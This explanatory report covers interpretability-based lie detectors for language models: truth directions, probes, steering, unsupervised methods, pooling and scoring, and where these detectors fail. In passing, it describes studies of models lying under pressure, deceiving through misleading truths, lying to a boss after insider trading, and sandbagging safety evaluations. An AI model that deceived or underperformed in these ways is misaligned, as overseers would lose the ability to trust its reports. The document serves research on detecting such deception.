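# Top-down interpretability and AI lie detectors

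## What can be read inside a language model

Top-down interpretability is a way of studying neural networks, particularly large language models. Researchers start with a high-level concept such as truth, honesty or harm and look for patterns in the network's internal activity that accompany it, without first working out how the network's individual parts produce its behaviour. They can then read these patterns, for instance to judge whether a model is lying as it writes an answer, or change them while the model runs to alter what it writes. In this report, an AI lie detector is a tool that reads such patterns to detect lying.

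Researchers had trained small classifiers on the internals of neural networks for years before Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the approach and set out a research programme for it in *Representation Engineering*. Representation engineering studies the internal patterns that correspond to high-level concepts, and involves both finding and changing them.

### From text to activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

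The design behind most large language models is the transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out in one line:

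h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ. Every layer reads this running vector and adds to it, and it is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps what one layer writes until a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

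An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. That makes about 131,000 numbers for each token, and some 26 million for an answer of 200 tokens. A customer who receives only the text cannot record these numbers. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can easily record all of them, but it is difficult to know what they mean.

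### Why a concept might be a direction

An activation of 4,096 numbers defines a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which a concept appears to vary, so the further a point lies along it, the more of the concept is present. In the standard example, if a model encodes gender as a direction, the step from "queen" to "king" should be nearly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks encode concepts in this way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it by writing the activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present.

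The transformer's design gives some reason to expect that a model stores information in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Layers write to the residual stream by addition and read from it by taking weighted sums. Suppose an early layer adds a fixed vector v whenever a statement is false. A later layer can then detect this with the dot product h · v, which multiplies the residual stream vector h by v entry by entry and adds up the results. A more complicated encoding would take more computation to read.

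The expectation often holds, but not always. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. The weak version stands mainly because almost nothing could refute it, so Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify the model, layer, concept and test data it applies to.

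Their survey includes an example of how much the choice of concept matters. Researchers trained a model on the moves of Othello, a board game played with black and white pieces, and then tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead had to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The activations did encode the board linearly, but in terms of whose piece it was, which the researchers had not thought of at first.

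A network seems to encode many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which further complicates lie detection. According to the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025), the network does this by giving concepts almost perpendicular directions, so that each interferes a little with others.

The same concept may also point in somewhat different directions in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analyse a toy case with red and blue squares and circles. Take the direction that separates squares from circles among the red shapes, and use it to sort the blue ones. Under mild assumptions the error rate is approximately

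Φ(−k · α)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, k measures how cleanly the blue shapes separate along their own direction, and α is the cosine of the angle between the red and the blue direction. When the two are parallel, α is 1 and the classifier transfers as well as it can. When they are perpendicular, α is 0, the error is 50%, and the classifier is guessing. In trained networks α seldom reaches 1. If lies about geography and lies about a company's accounts stand to each other as red shapes do to blue, a detector trained on the first kind will lose accuracy on the second.

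Researchers do not yet know why directions form for some concepts and not for others. They also cannot fully explain where directions form. The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues report that in experiments the clearest directions appear near the middle of the network.

### Reading with a probe, changing by steering

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays unchanged. A researcher collects texts with known labels, such as true and false answers, runs them through the model, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. The usual linear probe then learns a constant b and a list of weights w, which is a direction in activation space. It scores each activation h by computing sigmoid(w · h + b), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In *Inference-Time Intervention*,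 Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs built around common human misconceptions to train and test probes on LLaMA-7B. Their best probe reached 83.3% accuracy on pairs held back from training, against 50% for guessing. LLaMA-7B is now several generations old, but the basic procedure is still the same. A good result proves that the information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it, as Lee and colleagues stress.

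Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a direction, to change its output. At a chosen layer, and for each token the model produces, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + s · v, where v is the direction and s sets the strength. A positive s pushes the activation towards the concept, and a negative s pushes it away. If adding a "truth" direction makes the answers more accurate, that is evidence that the direction affects behaviour, which a probe alone can't provide. Neither probing nor steering guarantees that the direction represents only the intended concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction computed from a limited set of examples can pick up other things that happened to vary with the concept.

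### Bottom-up and top-down

Probing and steering leave most of what happens inside the network unexplained. Bottom-up research, usually called mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain it. Elhage and colleagues compare this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Researchers study neurons, attention heads (the parallel components of an attention layer) and circuits, which are groups of these parts that together carry out an identifiable step. Elhage and colleagues began with toy transformers of at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96, and could explain in detail how certain attention heads continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

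Zou and colleagues compared mechanistic interpretability and representation engineering to two views in neuroscience. Mechanistic interpretability corresponds to what they call the Sherringtonian view, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes. On this view, thinking results from specific neurons passing signals along specific connections. Representation engineering corresponds to the Hopfieldian view, after the physicist John Hopfield. On this view, thinking results from patterns of activity across populations of neurons, which can be described without tracing the connections between neurons. For example, to study how a monkey decides which way a cloud of dots is moving, a Sherringtonian follows the signal from motion-sensitive cells to the cells that add up the evidence. A Hopfieldian plots the joint activity of many cells as one point and tracks its movement towards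 one choice or the other.

In a talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Andy Zou also compared the approach to gas physics, where pressure, volume and temperature predict how a gas will behave without anyone tracking its molecules. The comparison is more a hope than a finding, because physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, while no one has a similar derivation for honesty in a language model. Neuroscientists have not settled on one view, and *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a session at the computational neuroscience conference CCN, tried to bring the two together. Zou and colleagues also want both top-down and bottom-up research, but they think the bottom-up kind will not be enough by itself.

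### False statements, lies, deception and hallucinations

A lie detector needs a definition of a lie, and the literature often runs four things together.

- A false statement disagrees with the facts.
- A lie is a statement that the model makes while believing it false.
- Deception is causing, or trying to cause, a false belief.
- A hallucination is false or unsupported content presented as fact, usually because the model lacks the knowledge.

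*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why text alone may not settle whether a model has hallucinated, lied or deceived. For example, a model might tell a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The same sentence could have three explanations. The model may have no information and have produced a plausible sentence, which is a hallucination. It may have absorbed the negative evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. If it believes the claim is false, that is a lie, even with no plan behind it. Or it may have an aim that the user's false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged, in which case it is both lying and deceiving.

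A model can deceive without lying. If asked whether the supplement works, it might reply that many customers report feeling calmer, which is true, but leave out the trials that found no effect. A detector that looks for a conflict between what a model says and what it believes would find none in this reply. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test for made-up content, while only three touch on statements that are true but misleading.

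Definitions also vary between papers. Shi and colleagues count hallucination as a form of deception because they go by the effect on the reader. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition to the definition of lying above, requiring that the speaker also intend the listener to accept the statement as true. This excludes falsehoods that the user openly asked for, which the broader definition counts as lies. Many experiments obtain false statements by asking for them, so whether those statements count as lies depends on the definition used.

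Zou and colleagues, following earlier work by Evans and colleagues, call a model truthful if it avoids asserting what is false, and honest if it asserts what it believes. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says "Sydney", it is honest but wrong. If it says "Canberra" in order to mislead, it is lying, even though the statement is true.

Ren and colleagues showed that models with more accurate beliefs are not always more honest. They defined a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, then put the model under pressure to say something else. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but score lower on honesty (−0.60). A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong would not have shown the second trend.

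### Scoring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide what score should raise an alarm. Here are ten hypothetical answers, four of them lies, with the scores a detector might give them. A higher score means "more likely a lie".

| Answer | What it is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | lie | 0.46 |
| B | lie | 0.41 |
| C | lie | 0.38 |
| D | honest | 0.35 |
| E | lie | 0.33 |
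| F | honest | 0.22 |
| G | honest | 0.18 |
| H | honest | 0.12 |
| I | honest | 0.09 |
| J | honest | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.30, the detector flags answers A to E. The true-positive rate is the share of lies that it flags, here four out of four, or 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags, here one out of six, or 17%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true-positive rate and the share of honest answers that it does not flag, here the mean of 100% and 83%, or 92%.

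AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Four lies and six honest answers make 24 pairs. The lie scores higher in every pair except E against D, so the AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank honest answers above lies.

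At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags nothing, even though the scores have not changed and the AUROC is still 0.96. It misses every lie, and its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance level. Plain accuracy would understate the failure, because six of the ten answers are honest and a detector that never flags anything is therefore right 60% of the time. At a threshold of 0.10, the detector catches all four lies but also flags four of the six honest answers.

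Such mistakes are easy to make. A developer may choose a threshold of 0.50 because it worked on the texts used to build the detector, then apply it to a different kind of conversation in which every score is lower. The detector still ranks the statements in the right order, but 0.50 is no longer the right place to divide honest statements from lies.

The false-positive rate also matters more when lies are rare. If ten of 10,000 answers are lies, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 100 false alarms and catches at most ten lies.

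## Finding a direction for truth or honesty

Researchers need a concept's direction before they can read the concept from a model's activations or steer the model with it. Zou and colleagues look for the directions for truth and honesty separately, using a procedure they named linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain imaging. The researcher designs contrasting prompts, collects the model's activations at chosen tokens, and fits a linear model to them.

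### Prompts and activations

For truth, the prompt contains a question and a possible answer. It begins with "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer" and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", so the model is about to produce a judgement and its activations should contain one. The wording around the examples matters. In a similar search for a direction for utility (roughly, how happy a situation is), Zou and colleagues got much lower accuracy when they gave the model the scenarios without any surrounding text.

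For honesty, the model is prompted to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and is given the same true statement as its reply in both cases. This makes a contrast pair, which is two inputs that differ only in the concept of interest. Because the model doesn't write either reply, the pair captures the difference between two assigned roles, which may not be the same as the difference between telling the truth and choosing to lie.

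The second step is to run the model on these prompts and save its activations. For truth, Zou and colleagues take the activation at the last token of the prompt. For honesty, they take the activation at every token of the reply, because the model has to stay in its role as it generates each one. The resulting direction can therefore be used to score each token of a new answer, but researchers still have to choose how to combine those scores into a verdict on the whole answer.

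The third step needs little data, typically between 5 and 128 examples. The resulting honesty direction was over 90% accurate at classifying whether a new example's prompt had asked for honesty or dishonesty. This was an easy test because it used the same kind of prompt that produced the direction.

### Fitting the linear model

The simplest way to get a direction from labelled examples is to subtract one average from the other:

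w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Here μ(true) is the mean activation over the true statements and μ(false) is the mean over the false ones. The method assumes that the two groups are alike, on average, in everything except truth. If the true statements were longer, w would partly be a direction for length.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2). The difference is (2, −1), and the midpoint between the averages is (2, 1.5). To classify a new activation h, subtract the midpoint and take the dot product with w. For h = (2.5, 1) this gives

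(2, −1) · (0.5, −0.5) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

The score is positive, so the probe classes the statement as true.

Logistic regression, the usual method for training a linear probe, also needs labels. It adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the following sum as small as possible:

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ], where p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The sum runs over the training examples, with y equal to 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Confident mistakes add the most to it. Logistic regression assumes that a flat boundary can separate the two groups reasonably well, and it looks for the best one. But Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that the best boundary need not reveal the direction along which the model represents truth. If some other property varies along a direction that is not perpendicular to truth, it adds noise to the scores, and logistic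 regression tilts w away from the truth direction to reduce that noise.

The two-number example can show the tilt. Suppose that within each group the second number varies more than the first, with a variance of 4 against 1, and that the two vary independently. A probe that allows for this divides each weight by the variance, which turns (2, −1) into (2, −0.25). The general formula is

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ(true) − μ(false))

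where Σ is now the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies within the groups and how the numbers vary together. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this same direction if it has unlimited data and both groups have the same covariance. The two probes can disagree. For h = (1.8, 0.5), the plain difference of means gives a score of 0.6, which is true, while the corrected probe gives −0.15, which is false. The correction helps on new examples of the same kind, but it relies on the covariance of the training data, so they leave it out when they test on a different kind of statement.

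Linear artificial tomography mostly uses a third method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues arrange the activations in pairs, take the difference within each pair, normalise it to get a vector d, and compute

v = the vector of length 1 that maximises Σ [ v · (d − d̄) ]²

where d̄ is the average of all the differences. PCA assumes that the concept is the largest thing that varies from pair to pair. It doesn't need labels, and it works better when the order within the pairs is random. If every difference ran from false to true, subtracting d̄ would remove most of what the researcher is looking for. In the two-number example, the differences would cluster around (2, −1) before normalisation. With half the pairs reversed, a second cluster appears around (−2, 1), and the line through both clusters is the truth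 direction. PCA cannot tell which end of that line is "true", so the researchers use a few labelled examples to settle this and to choose the layer.

Zou and colleagues compared these methods for finding a utility direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, a model from 2023. Logistic regression classified scenarios most accurately, but adding or subtracting its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means gave the best results overall across tests of classification, steering with the direction, and removing it from the activations.

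### Contrast-Consistent Search

Researchers can only label statements whose truth they know, which is a serious limit if they want to check a model that knows more than they do. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which finds a direction without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

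CCS takes a set of yes-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The language model processes both versions. CCS then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, since otherwise the most obvious difference between them would be the last word. Finally it trains a linear probe that assigns each version a probability of being true. Writing p⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" version and p⁻ for that of the "No" version, training minimises the average over all questions of

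[ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + [ min(p⁺, p⁻) ]²

The first term rewards consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A probe that gave 1 to every true version and 0 to every false one would have a loss of zero, but so would a probe that did the reverse. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether a high probability means true or false, and Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings.

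Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In one test, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. The model may still have had the right answers internally, but putting correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect, so the extra text may just have been unfamiliar to the model. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was lying.

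Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) replied in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many properties other than knowledge also fit the CCS loss. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it is absent. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller one would always be 0, so the loss would be zero even though the probe only detects whether the question mentions a banana. This proves that such a probe can exist, but not that training would find it.

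To see what training finds, they used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and the task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to chance (50%). PCA sorted the reviews by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, and only their random starting weights determined which ones.

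Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana" or "Shed", so a second experiment inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert with whom everyone agrees. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may simply have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

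In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but it never gave her opinion on the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on everything else. PCA mostly continued to give the right answers.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, and that CCS then picks up the next most prominent difference, whether or not it is truth. The same objection applies to linear artificial tomography, because PCA on paired differences was one of the methods that Farquhar and colleagues tested. A prompt that asks about truthfulness probably makes truth more prominent, but something else may still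 be more prominent.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of their experiments, which suggests that the right information was present but hard to find without labels. They expected this difficulty to persist because a good language model needs to represent what many different people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Labels may not fully solve the problem either, because von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many of eight earlier probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs.

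### The early evidence

The first results on truth came from models that are now several generations old. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for five of the topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so the results do not show that truth is a direction. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, with LLaMA2-7b ranging from 92% for cities to 69% for chemical elements. When asked directly whether sentences were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, OPT-6.7b had accuracies close to chance.

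The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. With the usual threshold of 0.5, accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Most of the sentences sounded plausible and scored above 0.5 whether or not they were true. Choosing the threshold using some of the new sentences raised the best accuracy to 71%. GPT-4, which saw only the text, got 84% right. These experiments tested whether the classifier could tell true sentences from false ones, and none involved a model that had a reason to lie, despite the paper's title.

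Azaria and Mitchell suggested that a model trained only to predict text might keep track of truth because this helps it predict what comes next. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is more likely to say that people once believed this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false. The network first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. Tests on full-sized language models supported this account, though it covers only one way a truth direction could arise.

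The most striking early gains came from Zou and colleagues, who tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat averaged 32.3% under the standard scoring method, which picks the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Picking the answer with the highest score along a truth direction raised the average to 56.8%, 60.6% or 60.7%, depending on which of three small sets of examples was used to find the direction. One set consisted of school science questions and another of five examples written by a model, so the gains did not come simply from learning the test. Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often knew the right answer and that much of the gap was due to dishonesty.

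The numbers do not quite support that conclusion. People often write down popular misconceptions, so a model can rank one as the most probable answer without asserting it. Zou and colleagues also asked the models to rate the truthfulness of each answer in words, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". This alone raised average accuracy to 47.2%. For the largest model, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 59.2%, and reading the activations added at most another 11 points. A large part of the gain therefore came from asking a better question, which did not require access to the model's internals.

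The best early evidence that truth is a direction comes from Marks and Tegmark, who used simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. To find where the model represents truth, they ran LLaMA-2-13B on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Replacing activations at the end of the statement, including at the full stop, made the model more likely to label it true. At these positions, the activations for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy.

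A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect how probable a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark checked this by training probes to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that makes no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on sets of statements where the true ones tended to be less probable than the false ones, so the activations contain information about truth beyond plausibility.

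They then added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, to test whether this changed how the model labeled them. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for the reverse, while logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two methods' scores were much closer.

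However, the difference-of-means direction for likely and unlikely text, which was useless for classifying truth, still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in LLaMA-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish translations they used for the test. A direction can evidently change whether a model labels statements true or false without being a direction for truth. And because all the statements tested were uncontroversial, the experiments could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

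### Statements with "not" in them

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues, and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". They also argued that such methods would struggle for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs. Their experiments used LLaMA 30b, according to a shorter version, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. The simplest failure, as Marks and Tegmark describe it, was that the Azaria and Mitchell probes did not generalize to statements containing the word "not".

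A probe for truth should have no trouble with "not". But suppose that the activations also encode whether two things are closely associated, as Paris and France are. In plain statements the two properties coincide, because the true ones link associated things. In negated statements they come apart. Here is a made-up case in which the first number of each activation encodes truth and the second encodes association:

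| Statement | True? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (1, −1) |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 1) |

A difference of means computed from the first two statements is (2, 2). This direction gives those statements scores of 4 and −4, but it gives both negated statements a score of 0, so the probe can't tell which is true. If association were encoded twice as strongly, with 2 and −2 in place of 1 and −1, the direction would be (2, 4), and the probe would misclassify both negated statements. Using all four statements fixes this because association averages out. The direction is then (2, 0), and every score has the right sign.

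Marks and Tegmark found a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were roughly perpendicular further on and lined up in later layers. Training probes on both statements and their opposites also made the probes more accurate on other kinds of statements.

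Bürger and colleagues (2024) addressed the negation problem by using two directions instead of one. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes the method as projecting activations onto a truth direction and a polarity direction, where polarity is whether a sentence affirms or denies something. The probe can then account for the effect of "not", and it generalizes better from one set of statements to another.

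The two-dimensional probe handles negation, but it did not work as a general lie detector. Moustafa and colleagues trained one on honest and deceptive responses and tested it on four sets of lies, which included denying knowledge of a user's gender and of how to do something dangerous. Its average AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and ordinary logistic regression got 0.47. The activations did contain the information. When the researchers asked the model after each response whether it had been deceptive, and trained a separate probe for each set on the activations that followed, the average rose to 0.93.

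## Turning a direction into a lie detector

A direction gives a score for a single activation. An answer of 200 tokens from a model with 32 layers has 6,400 activations, but a lie detector's user wants one verdict on the whole answer. The developer therefore has to choose which layers and tokens to read, how to combine their scores, and how high the combined score must be to flag the answer. The developer must also choose whether to read activations from the answer itself or from the model's reply to a follow-up question, as Moustafa and colleagues did.

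### A score for every token

Zou and colleagues built an early detector from their honesty direction. They computed one honesty vector per layer. As the model writes an answer, the detector takes the activation at each token in the middle 20 layers, where the vectors had best separated honest from dishonest prompts. The score at token t is

score(t) = −Σ h(ℓ, t) · v(ℓ)

where the sum runs over those 20 layers, h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ, and v(ℓ) is that layer's honesty vector. The minus sign makes a high score mean dishonesty.

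The detector was over 90% accurate on prompts like those used to produce the vectors. The evidence that it works on other lies is a few illustrative conversations in which the model had a reason to lie but wasn't told to. The detector's scores were visibly higher when Vicuna-33B-Uncensored denied killing someone than when it admitted to copying homework.

In a longer example, the model plays a student who got a D− and secretly threw away the teacher's gradebook. The teacher asks students to report their own grades. The model first says it would report the D−. When the user adds that the student needs to avoid a bad grade, the model says it would claim a B+, and the score rises. But the score is also high where the model only writes about lying. For example, it is high on the phrase "say that I did better" in the first answer, where the model is arguing for telling the truth.

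Zou and colleagues concluded that the detector picks up activity associated with lying as well as lies themselves. The example only weakly supports even the claim about lies themselves, because the model describes deceiving a teacher but openly tells the user that the B+ would be a lie.

They also looked at the probabilities behind the honest answer, where the model gave D 39.8% and C 37.3%, and took these as a sign of potential dishonesty. A model that was simply unsure what the student would say could produce the same numbers. They did not combine the token scores into a verdict or set a threshold, so the detector has no measured catch rate or false-positive rate.

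### Combining the scores

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists six ways to turn token scores into one number, a step known as pooling. The simplest are to average the scores, take the highest, or use only the last token's. Another is to slide a short window along the text, average the scores inside it at each position, and keep the highest average. Here is how three of these methods would score three made-up answers of 100 tokens each.

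| Answer | Mean | Highest token | Highest 5-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: five neighbouring tokens score 4, the rest 0 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 |
| Honest: every token scores 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Honest: one token scores 5, the rest 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the lie because the 95 other tokens dilute the five that matter. Using the highest token score avoids this, but then a single odd token ranks the third answer first. The window ranks the answers correctly here, though it would work less well on a lie only one token long, such as "No".

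This dilution is a practical problem in long texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini models. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where the harmful part may be a small share of the text. Replacing averages with maximums improved the results.

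A probe can also learn which tokens to weigh most. Attention pooling, in its simplest form, computes

score = Σ a(t) · (v · h(t)), where a(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σ exp(q · h(j))

Here h(t) is the activation at token t, and the second sum runs over all tokens j. Training finds the vectors q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and v, which determines its score. Some newer probes also combine several layers, as *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes.

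No pooling method is best everywhere. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on one model and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data. The method also has to suit how the direction was found. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), reading only the last token was significantly better than averaging or taking the maximum in 8 of 12 comparisons, and never significantly worse. The directions scored with the maximum had been found on last tokens and did not carry over to the rest of the text.

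### A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used almost the same training examples as Zou and colleagues, but built a detector that gives a verdict. They wanted to catch models that mislead someone in pursuit of a goal. The main steps, as described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), are as follows.

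1. Give the model the same true statement, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, as its reply to an honest and a dishonest prompt.
2. Drop the last five tokens of the reply, so that what remains could still end truthfully or falsely.
3. Record the activation at each remaining token, at one layer, and train a logistic regression to predict which prompt came first.
4. To judge a new answer, score its tokens and take the mean.
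5. Raise an alarm if the mean is above a threshold that only 1% of answers to ordinary, harmless requests exceed.

The probe reads only the reply, because if it also read the prompt, it could just detect the word "honest" or "dishonest" there. In an example from Bajwa and Poesio, who rebuilt this design, the probe reads 7 of the 56 tokens. Those 7 tokens are identical in the honest and dishonest versions of the conversation, so any difference in their activations must come from the instruction. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which reused the recipe, explains that dropping the last tokens should make the probe capture an intent to be dishonest instead of falsehood in the text.

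Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in situations quite unlike the training examples. In one, taken from earlier work, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it an opportunity to lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), who describe this scenario in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that a model playing this part is really deceiving anyone. Another test used 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has an incentive to lie, each with one honest and one deceptive answer.

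The AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations, a strong result for a probe trained on half-finished statements about whales and planets. However, the probe sometimes flagged honest answers. Natarajan and colleagues trained a similar probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. When the model played a company spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about whether Boeing had known of software problems in the 737 MAX, the probe flagged that answer too.

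To find out which design choices matter most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompt pairs, facts, layers and token selections. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. The prompt pair accounted for a similar share, 71.0%, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Developers should therefore spend more effort on the instructions than on the facts that follow them.

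The figure for layers is small, but it comes from comparing only three layers and doesn't show that any layer will work. Von Klinski and colleagues normally chose the earliest layer at which a probe did best on held-out examples of its own training data. For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, this rule gave layer 4, presumably because the two instructions are easy to tell apart even at a very early layer. They instead used layer 22, which worked best on a separate set of role-play lies.

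### Thresholds and false alarms

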